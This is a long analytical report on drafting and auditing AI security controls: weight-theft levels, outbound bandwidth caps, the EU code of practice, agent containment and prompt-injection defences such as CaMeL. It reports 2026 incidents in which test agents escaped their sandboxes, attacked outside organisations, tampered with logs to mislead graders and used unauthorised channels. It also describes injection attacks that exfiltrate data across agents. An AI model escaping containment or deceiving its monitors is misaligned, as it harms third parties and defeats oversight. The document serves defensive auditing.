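Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over three years, those experts would put in 3,000 person-years of work. An auditor might hire ten testers for three months, which is 2.5 person-years. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't try some of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list, such as extortion and armed break-ins.

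A year without a detected theft proves little, because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. A test in which ten people spend three months trying to copy the weights is still worth running, because if they succeed, the system falls short of SL5. If they fail, the auditor knows only that the system withstood that attempt.

RAND therefore drew up a list of security measures for each class of attacker. Experts scored how feasible each method of theft was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed the defence against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if the experts gave a method 1 for criminal syndicates and 3 for leading state agencies, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two stronger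 ones. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

Having the measures on these lists doesn't guarantee that the attacker would fail. An auditor could reasonably report that a company has every SL4 measure on the 2024 list, but not that a state agency would fail to steal its weights. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

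Some of the measures also need an assessment procedure. RAND's lists include two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If one administrator manages two firewalls from different manufacturers, one auditor might count them as two layers, while another might count them as one because an attacker who takes over the administrator's account gets past both.

### Ninety days of access logs

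RAND's online guide to AI security has some controls that are much easier to audit. Control COP.PIS-2 in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for cameras and "access logging with 90‑day retention" at companies' computing facilities. An auditor can compare the oldest log entries with delivery receipts from the same day. Auditors might disagree about whether the 90 days also apply to camera footage, but probably about little else. None of the guide's other controls for the design phase sets a number.

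However, RAND doesn't link the 90 days to a particular attacker. Ninety days of access logs are enough if staff notice a burglary the next morning, but not if a spy enters with the cleaners and stays undetected for years. A company that names its attacker can choose a better figure. If it expects some intrusions to go unnoticed for two years, it should keep its logs for longer than that, and the auditor can check that it meets the figure it chose.

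### A cap on outbound data

A developer can make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit can be low because a frontier model's answers are much smaller than its weights. The minimum time to steal the weights is their size divided by the limit. At 1 MB per second, copying 1 TB takes about 11.6 days. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, it takes about 13 minutes.

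Thiergart and colleagues add such a cap to SC-07(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration. They want hardware to enforce it, since an intruder who takes over a server could switch off a limit in its software. They don't set a rate, so the company has to choose one that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". They also leave the frequency of exfiltration tests blank, as NIST does.

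An auditor would start with the company's calculation and then check four things.

| What the auditor checks | How | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The cap | Inspect the hardware and add up the limits on every outbound connection | Ten connections with 1 MB per second each, which together let 1 TB out in 28 hours |
| Exceptions | Compare the list of approved large transfers with the copies of the weights at other sites | A copy that no approved transfer explains |
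| Alerts | Send an unusual amount of data at a permitted speed and time the response | Nobody responds before a thief would have finished |
| A trial transfer | Send out 10 GB of random data as fast as possible | The file arrives in much less than 2 hours and 47 minutes |

Random data is best for the trial because it contains no secrets and compression can't make it smaller. The auditor should repeat the trial with an administrator's account, because a real intruder might have one.

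### When the cap stops helping

The same cap protects a small model much less. At 1 MB per second, a thief can copy a 20 GB model in under six hours. A thief can also shrink a 1 TB model to 250 GB by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality, and then copy it in less than three days.

A delay of 11.6 days is useful only if someone notices the theft in that time. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to work even if nobody notices, which requires a much lower limit. For a theft of 1 TB to take three years, the company would have to set the cap at about 11 kB per second.

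Such a low limit would rule out most public services. Models produce text in tokens, which are word fragments of roughly 4 bytes each. A cap of 1 MB per second allows 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. At 11 kB per second, the system could serve only about 50 people at once. A chatbot with a million simultaneous users would need 200 MB per second, and a thief using all of that capacity could copy 1 TB in 83 minutes.

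RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The arithmetic suggests that both sides could be right about different systems. A cap can work well for a model that a few hundred researchers use internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the protected area, for example by sending out only the model's final answer without its reasoning.

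A thief can also avoid the network. Under the SL5 draft, transfers above the cap travel on encrypted physical media, so the company has to guard those disks and their keys. An attacker could also train a new model on the protected model's answers. The cap limits how many answers leave, but not how useful they are. The cap does almost nothing to protect research ideas, which someone can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives research ideas a separate set of five levels and lists 44 ways to steal them.

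A drafter could make one requirement fit models of different sizes by setting a time instead of a speed:

*Hardware limits the combined outbound traffic from all systems that hold a model's weights, so that copying the weights would take at least 30 days, even in compressed form.*

For a model that compresses to 250 GB, a cap of about 96 kB per second would make copying the weights out take 30 days, and any auditor could repeat the calculation. The 30 days are illustrative, but the period should be longer than the company needs to notice and stop a slow leak. The company can measure that time in an exercise. A scope rule would have to exempt large public chatbots from the cap and require other protections for them.

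### Two-person approval and what developers disclose

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its model weights and requiring two people to approve access to the weights. It called the bandwidth limits preliminary and aimed these protections mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. About a year earlier, OpenAI had written that access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from several people. Both companies may have changed their controls since. Staff from both are acknowledged in the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues say this doesn't imply endorsement.

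Anthropic's announcement didn't give the limit, so a reader couldn't calculate how long a theft would take. Two-person approval is easier to describe in public, but an auditor still has to test it. The auditor can request a transfer of a dummy file and try to complete it with one approval. A second attempt should use two accounts that belong to the same engineer, because some systems count accounts instead of people. The approval records are also worth reading, because a second person who usually approves within five seconds probably isn't reviewing the requests.

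### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers define their security by the attacker. The Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers first write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their protections must stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' capabilities. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. A developer that doesn't expect a state to attack could leave states out.

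An appendix sets 25 objectives and lists measures for each. For example, developers must be able to account for every stored copy of unreleased weights, and the listed measure is a register of all devices and locations that hold a copy. An auditor can search the developer's storage for very large files and compare the results with the register.

Most of the listed measures are less exact. Only two include a figure: encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check, at least every six months, of who and what may access the weights. Five apply only "as appropriate". Output rate limiting appears as an example, but with no rate specified, so a company could cite a cap of 1 GB per second, which would let 1 TB out in 17 minutes. Two-person approval isn't on the list.

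A developer can replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. Unlike a company using the customised approach in PCI DSS, it doesn't have to show that the alternative protects at least as well as the listed measure. This matters because seven of the objectives call for "prevention", though no measure prevents every unauthorised access, and eight call only for the "reduction" of a risk, which almost any measure achieves slightly. For instance, the code lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. A developer could argue that instructing the model not to do so also reduces the risk. The Security Goal would give the assessor a better basis for rejecting this argument, because the alternative would have to stop every attacker the developer has named. Those attackers should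 include models that try to escape, since the code treats them as an insider threat.

Developers have to justify each alternative measure in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and describe how far their protections match guidance such as RAND's. But the code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer that rates its security team highly could decide that it doesn't need them.

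The code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. However, the commitment includes no method for comparing a model that is better at biology with one that is better at programming.

### How the Commission has used its powers

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine for inadequate security measures is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa, 2026).

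The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, including how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned training data and copyright. Developers can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

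The Commission also asked about incidents in which AI agents under test had attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported requests about such incidents on 14 September, but unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* placed them in October. Both companies' agents escaped their test environments, so an auditor would have to confirm that a sandbox exists and also try to escape from it.

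Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The implications for the theft of an unreleased model are less clear. The code commits its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, to protecting weights throughout a model's life, but the thief might never use the stolen copy in the EU.

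In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not ruled on whether either company's security measures were adequate, so other developers can't yet use these cases to judge what it will accept.

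The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment. Testing there could show what a model does, but would reveal little about whether someone can copy the weights from the developer's network. To check that, the Commission needs documents, inspections and trial transfers. If developers had to hand over weights for the tests, the Commission would have to protect them to the same standard as the developers.

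### What to publish and what to keep secret

Customers and outside researchers could judge a developer's security much better if it published its exact controls, but attackers would read them too. RAND accepts that developers have information they can't responsibly share. It also warns that one security team's unusual view of the risks could harm people far outside the company. RAND's measures for SL4 include designating which details of the weight security system are sensitive, so the public may know least about how the most dangerous models are protected.

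Some details help a thief far more than others. Knowing that hardware caps outbound data at 1 MB per second, or about 86 GB a day, doesn't let a thief copy the weights any faster. But a thief who knows that an alert goes off at 20 GB a day can take 19 GB a day and have 1 TB after 53 days. The developer could therefore publish the cap and show the alert threshold only to the auditor. It could also publish how many people must approve a transfer without naming them, since attackers might try to bribe or threaten them.

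Under the EU code, developers have to give the AI Office an unredacted report by the time they put a model on the market, unless national security law requires redactions. The office can then compare the exact controls of several developers, which customers can't do. Together, the reports describe the defences of many of the most valuable models, so states that want the weights would want the reports too, and the AI Office needs strong security of its own.

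A public summary by the auditor would give customers some of what they need. It could name the attackers in the developer's goal, list the measures the auditor tested, and report how many exceptions were open and whether a trial transfer stayed within the cap. The developer could also publish a hash of its confidential controls, and the auditor could quote it in the summary. Customers could then tell whether the developer had changed the document since the audit, without reading it. The document should include a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider who knew most of the text could try different values for the alert threshold until the hash matched.

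## Drafting one control in full for what an AI agent can reach

A developer can secure its model weights against theft and still fail to contain its agents. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems from environments that staff believed had no internet access. The companies' accounts show which safeguards they had assumed and which were missing, so a drafter can use them to work out what a control must cover.

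### What the two companies had assumed

Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computers, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its test environment had no direct internet access but could use some internal services. OpenAI assumed that agents couldn't escape through those services, but in July agents escaped through one of them and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after that attack began.

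There had been earlier signs. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They fixed the flaws they knew of, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several of these signs.

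OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The earliest incident dated from April. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, criticised Anthropic because the incident went undetected for roughly three months and nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught it.

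| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed safeguard | Blocking direct internet access would contain the agents | The partner's environment had no internet access |
| Missing safeguard | Independent barriers around internal services, and a firm rule to stop after a warning | A check of the connection before each test, and live monitoring |
| Main changes | Approved destinations only, two separate layers of network isolation, boundaries that agents can't alter, and automated tests of the controls | No internet by default, a check before every test, supervised attempts to escape, and software that blocks suspicious actions |

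### A requirement that passes on paper

Suppose a catalogue requires that "test environments are isolated". An auditor who read the policy, the network diagram and the agents' instructions would probably have passed both companies. At Anthropic's partner, the design was adequate on this point but the environment didn't match it, so the control failed in operation. At OpenAI, the block on direct access worked as intended, but the design was at fault because it left an indirect route.

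An auditor who read the records of 25 runs picked at random from Anthropic's 141,006 would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding one of the six. Trying to open a public website from inside the misconfigured environment would have revealed the problem in seconds. But OpenAI's environment would have passed the same test because direct access was blocked, so a drafter can't rely on a connection test alone.

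A drafter also cannot rely on tests of how the model behaves. Anthropic later wrote that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its audits before release. It has since added a test with a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.

### Least privilege for agents

Least privilege, which NIST's AC-06 already requires for ordinary accounts, is harder to apply to an agent because one agent may do many tasks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. For example, a shop's support agent with a valid account in the payment system could refund €20 to the customer it is talking to or €20,000 to a stranger.

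The limits therefore have to cover records, actions and amounts as well as systems. The payment system should enforce them, because a fixed limit there still holds if an attacker hijacks the agent. Access should also end with the task. If a coding agent needs to change one repository on Monday and only read another on Tuesday, it should lose permission to change the first when Monday's task ends.

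Instructions to the agent are useful too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its public product's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than telling the agent it has no access, which may be false. But an instruction shouldn't count as a barrier, because the agent may ignore it.

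### The first draft

This draft combines measures from both companies' accounts with the parts of a control an auditor needs. A run is one period in which an agent works on a task.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Objective | An agent can reach only what its task requires, even if an attacker hijacks it or it looks for a way around its limits. |
| Scope rule | The control covers every AI system that can call a tool, run code or open a network connection, in use, testing or training. |
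| Measure 1: list | The organisation lists every destination the agent may reach and blocks all others. |
| Measure 2: barriers | Two independent barriers enforce the list. The agent can't change either. |
| Measure 3: connection test | Before each run, software inside the agent's environment tries to reach forbidden destinations. The run starts only if every attempt fails. |
| Measure 4: logs | The organisation logs the agent's connections and tool calls on a system that the agent can't alter. |
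| Measure 5: alarm | If the agent tries to reach a forbidden destination, staff stop it within the stop time unless they establish that the alarm was false. |
| Measure 6: escape test | At set intervals, a skilled tester tries to get out of a copy of the environment. |
| Parameters | Number of forbidden destinations to try, stop time, log retention, interval between escape tests, longest exception |
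| Assessment procedure | The auditor matches every run on the computing bill to a connection test, tries a forbidden destination of their own choice, switches off one barrier in a copy to see whether the other holds, tries to delete a log entry from the agent's account, and sets off an alarm at night to time the response. |
| Evidence | The list, the settings of both barriers, the test results, the logs and the alarm records |
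| Exceptions | A named manager outside the agent's team may allow one extra destination for a limited time, if someone watches the run live and can stop it. |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model, tools, permissions, network or supporting services, or any successful connection to a forbidden destination. The agent stays off until the environment passes a new escape test. |

The logs need protection because agents may try to change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to mislead the automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

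For the escape test, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model itself look for a way out under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.

The exception covers tests that need internet access. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. A list of destinations can't prevent this, so someone has to watch what the agent does online. Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) would instead test the models most capable of cyberattacks in fully isolated environments.

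### The draft applied to three agents

The first agent answers a shop's customers and issues refunds. The second writes and tests code at a bank. The third is a model in training at a frontier developer, where thousands of copies attempt practice tasks. All values in the table are illustrative.

| Parameter | Customer-support agent | Coding agent in a bank | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
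| Allowed destinations | Order database, refund system, model supplier | One code repository, internal package store, model supplier | The developer's own model service |
| Forbidden destinations to try | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Stop time | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Log retention | 180 days | 1 year | 2 years |
| Interval between escape tests | 6 months | 3 months | 1 week |
| Longest exception | 7 days | 30 days | 1 day |

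Two of these values follow fairly directly from the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July. If it had deleted its test records after 90 days, it would have had none from before 24 April. The frontier developer therefore needs to keep its records for much longer.

The control also needs a short deadline for stopping the agent. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. But in one of the incidents Anthropic described, a model published a malicious software package that was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time.

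#### The customer-support agent

If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and each counts as a run, the draft is too strict, because it requires 50,000 connection attempts a day in an environment that hasn't changed.

The draft is also too loose for this agent because it limits only which systems the agent can reach. The order database is on the permitted list, so an attacker who hijacks one conversation might still get another customer's address from it.

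#### The coding agent

Coding tools may look for packages on public websites by default. If the bank's agents do this 200 times a day, staff have to investigate 200 harmless alarms and will probably start to dismiss them.

The package store causes the opposite problem. GitLab, which makes software for storing and building code, warns that if an agent takes over an allowed service, it also gains that service's connections. If the store can fetch files from the internet, a single software flaw may let the agent do so too. The draft doesn't mention this indirect route, which OpenAI overlooked.

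GitLab's own product also shows why a test before each run is useful. It normally runs a coding agent inside a sandbox, but if the sandbox can't start, the agent may run without it, with only a warning in the log. An administrator can make such runs fail instead, but GitLab says this setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image. GitLab recommends testing the sandbox from inside and printing the results, which an auditor could use as evidence.

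#### The training environment

Training changes the model at every step, so a rule that requires a new escape test after "any change to the model" would stop training. A single test at the start wouldn't be enough either. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

A less obvious weakness of the connection test is that it can't detect when one of the two barriers is off, because the other still blocks every forbidden attempt. A developer could pass the test every day while relying on a single barrier, as Anthropic had largely done.

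A developer can also give its agents less reason to look for a way out by setting tasks that can be solved. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel. Anthropic now asks partners to check that each task has a solution.

### The revised control

The revision changes five parts and leaves the others as they were.

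| Part | Revised wording |
|---|---|
| Measure 1: list | The organisation lists every system the agent may reach, the records it may read and the actions it may take there. The list includes anything those systems could reach for the agent. The organisation blocks everything else. |
| Measure 2: barriers | Two barriers enforce the list. The agent can't change either, and no single account, setting or shared service can open both. |
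| Measure 3: connection test | Whenever software creates, restarts or reconfigures the environment, and at least once a day, a test from inside tries forbidden destinations, records and actions. It checks each barrier separately. No agent runs there unless every attempt fails. |
| Measure 5: alarm | Software blocks every forbidden attempt. It stops the agent within the stop time if the agent gets through, tries a second route, or tries to change a barrier or a log. A person decides whether to restart it. |
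| Retest triggers | A new model; a change to tools, permissions, network or supporting services; or any success in reaching something off the list. During training, the organisation also retests at set intervals and whenever forbidden attempts double within a week. After a success, the agent stays off until the environment passes. |

The shop can now test once a day and after each restart, but it has to include another customer's order among the forbidden records. The bank has to disconnect its package store from the internet and let staff add new packages after a scan. Because software does the stopping, all three organisations could cut the stop time to a minute.

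This version would very probably have caught the open connection at Anthropic's partner. The outcome at OpenAI is less certain because connection tests don't check for unknown flaws in permitted services, though a second barrier might have held. The retest trigger would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but only if the team that noticed the internet access had reported it to someone with the authority to stop the agents.

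The company still decides what a task requires, as it does under ETSI's provision on permissions. Tighter limits can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use when software enforced limits on the authority that agents pass to one another.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The control limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but a drafter can also restrict how agents are built. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session: the ability to process untrustworthy input (A), to access sensitive systems or private data (B), and to change something or communicate with the outside (C). An agent that needs all three should have supervision, for instance from a person who approves its actions.

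Meta's main example is an email assistant. A spam message could tell the assistant to forward private mail to an attacker, but this attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. The developer could prevent the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check each message to a new recipient.

An auditor can check much of this from a list of the agent's inputs, accounts and tools, without running thousands of attacks or estimating an attack success rate. Two auditors may still disagree about what is "untrustworthy". Meta counts close friends as trustworthy senders, for example, but an attacker might have taken over a friend's account.

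An agent may also change its properties during a session. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet and then switches to internal systems with its outside communication disabled. The auditor has to test that outside communication stays off, because the agent may already have read a malicious page.

The shop's support agent has all three properties because it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and pays refunds. Approving 800 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take a person six hours and 40 minutes, and someone who does this all day may well stop reading the requests. The security vendor Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval moves the burden to the user, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way the rule can fail. Meta also accepts that some agents, such as those working in the background, don't fit the rule easily. It is researching whether other AI systems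 could supervise agents, but an auditor would then have to test those systems as well.

The 2026 incidents show a different limit of Meta's rule. In Anthropic's tests, models that started without access to sensitive data or systems still broke into real companies, with no prompt injection involved. Anthropic concluded that advanced agents are a substantial threat even in environments without sensitive information. This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that a prompt injection will have no meaningful impact on an agent without access to sensitive data or systems. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege.

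### Separating instructions from data in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but prevents untrusted text from determining which actions it takes. CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to Ben. In the design that *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, one model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the second model may include that instruction in the summary, but it can't add another email to the program.

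An attacker could still corrupt the data. If the program looks up Ben's address in the notes, for instance, a false address there could send the summary to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against security policies before each tool call.

A drafter could turn the main idea into a requirement:

*No text from an untrusted source reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions.*

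The auditor can put an invented phrase into a document, give the agent a task that uses the document, and search everything the planning model received for the phrase. The system fails if the phrase appears there even once.

#### The cost in completed tasks

Published results differ on how much CaMeL limits the tasks an agent can complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while keeping task performance comparable. Later measurements are much less favourable.

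| Source | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 29 of 97 | 59 with SecureClaw |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) | 18 of 48 with policy checks on | Roughly twice as many with Randori, the system it proposes |
| *Kairos* (2026) | Fewer than half | More with simple defences in the prompt, which barely reduced attacks |

CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the SecureClaw comparison. But each of these sources proposes a rival system, and SecureClaw had to adapt CaMeL to its test. The results also come from different setups, so the percentages aren't comparable.

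*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also found a substantial drop in performance, though a smaller one for the strongest models. Co-author Ilia Shumailov helped design CaMeL. The paper traces most failures to the need to write the whole program before seeing any data. A request such as "do what my landlord's email asks" is hard for CaMeL because the actions it requires depend on what the email says. An ordinary agent would read the email and then decide what to do.

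Some of the lost tasks may be unsafe under any policy. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. TypeGuard, which has similar policies, completed 15 without them and 8 with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that TypeGuard's designers observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user to confirm them. Randori lets a developer approve specific uses of untrusted data, which recovers some tasks but gives up a measured amount of security.

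CaMeL can also be expensive to run on agents that operate a computer's screen, because the first model has to write long plans that cover many possible situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running 17 tasks with up to five attempts each cost $5.40, or about 32 cents per task. Adding one more defence raised the total to $11.57.

#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as trusted instructions and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

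Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models and 949 attacks on each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with separate channels. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without a defence. They caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

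An auditor of such a system should therefore follow the invented phrase from agent to agent. Even then, untrusted data can influence which of the program's planned branches the agent takes. For example, if a program pays invoices marked "approved" and rejects all others, a forged mark can trigger a payment. The software that tracks where values came from can miss some of these indirect influences.

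#### Later designs

CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call while the program runs, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. If a bank requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network, their software can reject a program that lacks the approval step and return it to the model for repair. This gives an auditor a written rule and a record of each check. However, the method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

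*Kairos* enforces security at the boundary between the agent and other systems. On a set of open-ended tasks, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, compared with 37.8% reported for an undefended agent. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 51.7% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, compared with the undefended agent's 55.5%, so an attacker might still disrupt the defended agent's work without taking control of it.

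A drafter could reasonably require CaMeL's separation for the support agent, whose few routine tasks are easy to plan in advance. The separation probably suits the coding agent less well, because that agent has to read error messages before choosing its next step. For the coding agent, the drafter could let the bank use another measure that passes the same attack tests, such as a check at the system boundary. In the training environment, the separation wouldn't stop a model that plans an attack itself, so the developer would still depend on the barriers.

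## What audits found under Cyber Essentials and New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Few AI security schemes have run long enough to produce public results, but researchers have studied two older schemes that differ sharply in precision. Cyber Essentials, a British certificate, has specific technical controls for ordinary office computers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software but lets employers judge whether the law covers their software. Neither scheme is about AI security, so the results are only indirect evidence of how to word AI controls.

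### Five controls for ordinary computers

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and patch management (installing vendors' fixes for software flaws). Suppliers need a certificate for some government contracts.

An organisation assesses itself for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate. For the Plus certificate, an outside assessor also tests the organisation's computers. According to the UK government, certifiers issued 38,591 basic and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to 30 June 2025, so about three quarters depended on the organisation's own answers.

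Much of this is easy to check because an assessor can see it on the computer. For patch management, the assessor can compare the version of a program on a laptop with the vendor's latest one, and a second assessor checking the same laptop should reach the same verdict. Self-assessment is weaker even with wording this exact, because a manager may honestly answer that every laptop is up to date without knowing that the updates failed on three of them.

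### How many known flaws the controls stop

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a study funded by the UK government, examined whether the five controls work. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 that a public catalogue had listed in two years. They then used network plans, settings and interviews to work out which of the 200 applied to each of four firms: a finance company, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attack on each of those vulnerabilities.

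Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm.

| Effect of the five controls | Vulnerabilities | Why some remained |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 95 (69%) | |
| Partly stopped | 40 (29%) | For 38, protection depended on the vendor releasing a patch. For the other 2, the firm could only block known malicious websites. |
| Not stopped | 2 (1.5%) | Nobody could fix the flaw in the device or software. |

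The share of vulnerabilities fully stopped was similar at all four firms, from 62% to 72%. The overall figure of 69% is based on a sample of 137 vulnerabilities and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That margin accounts only for which vulnerabilities were sampled, and four firms can't represent every small business.

The UK government's 2024 impact evaluation of the scheme gives a much higher number. It cites the team's 2015 report as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities originating from the internet. That figure counts both fully and partly mitigated vulnerabilities, and adding those two groups in the table gives 98.5%. But a company whose software vendor takes three months to release a patch may be exposed for that long. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) gives the 2015 result as 131 of 200, or 66%, which is much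 closer to the 69% in the later article.

The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, goes further and says the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". Such and colleagues tested only remote attacks with widely available tools, leaving out phishing, malicious insiders and attackers who pick a particular target and keep trying.

The study also measured design effectiveness rather than operating effectiveness. The researchers asked what would happen if a firm applied the controls almost perfectly. They noted that certified firms may not do so, and called for research on how well assessments show whether a firm follows the rules. The article doesn't report how often the two researchers disagreed before settling on a verdict, which would have helped show how clear the controls are.

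A precisely worded rule can stop a firm from doing its job. One of the four firms, a web developer, had to keep several versions of various browsers to test customers' websites, which a rule to run only the latest version would have prevented. The scheme's only remaining defence against the flaws in those browsers was a list of blocked websites. A drafter could deal with this case by allowing an alternative measure, such as running the old browsers on a computer that can reach only the websites under test.

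### The insurance figures

Insurance claims might show whether certified organisations are safer in practice. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. An earlier figure was 80%. According to CyberSmart, a company in the certification business, that figure compared certified organisations with ones that had the same insurance policy but no certificate (blog post, *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report*, 2024).

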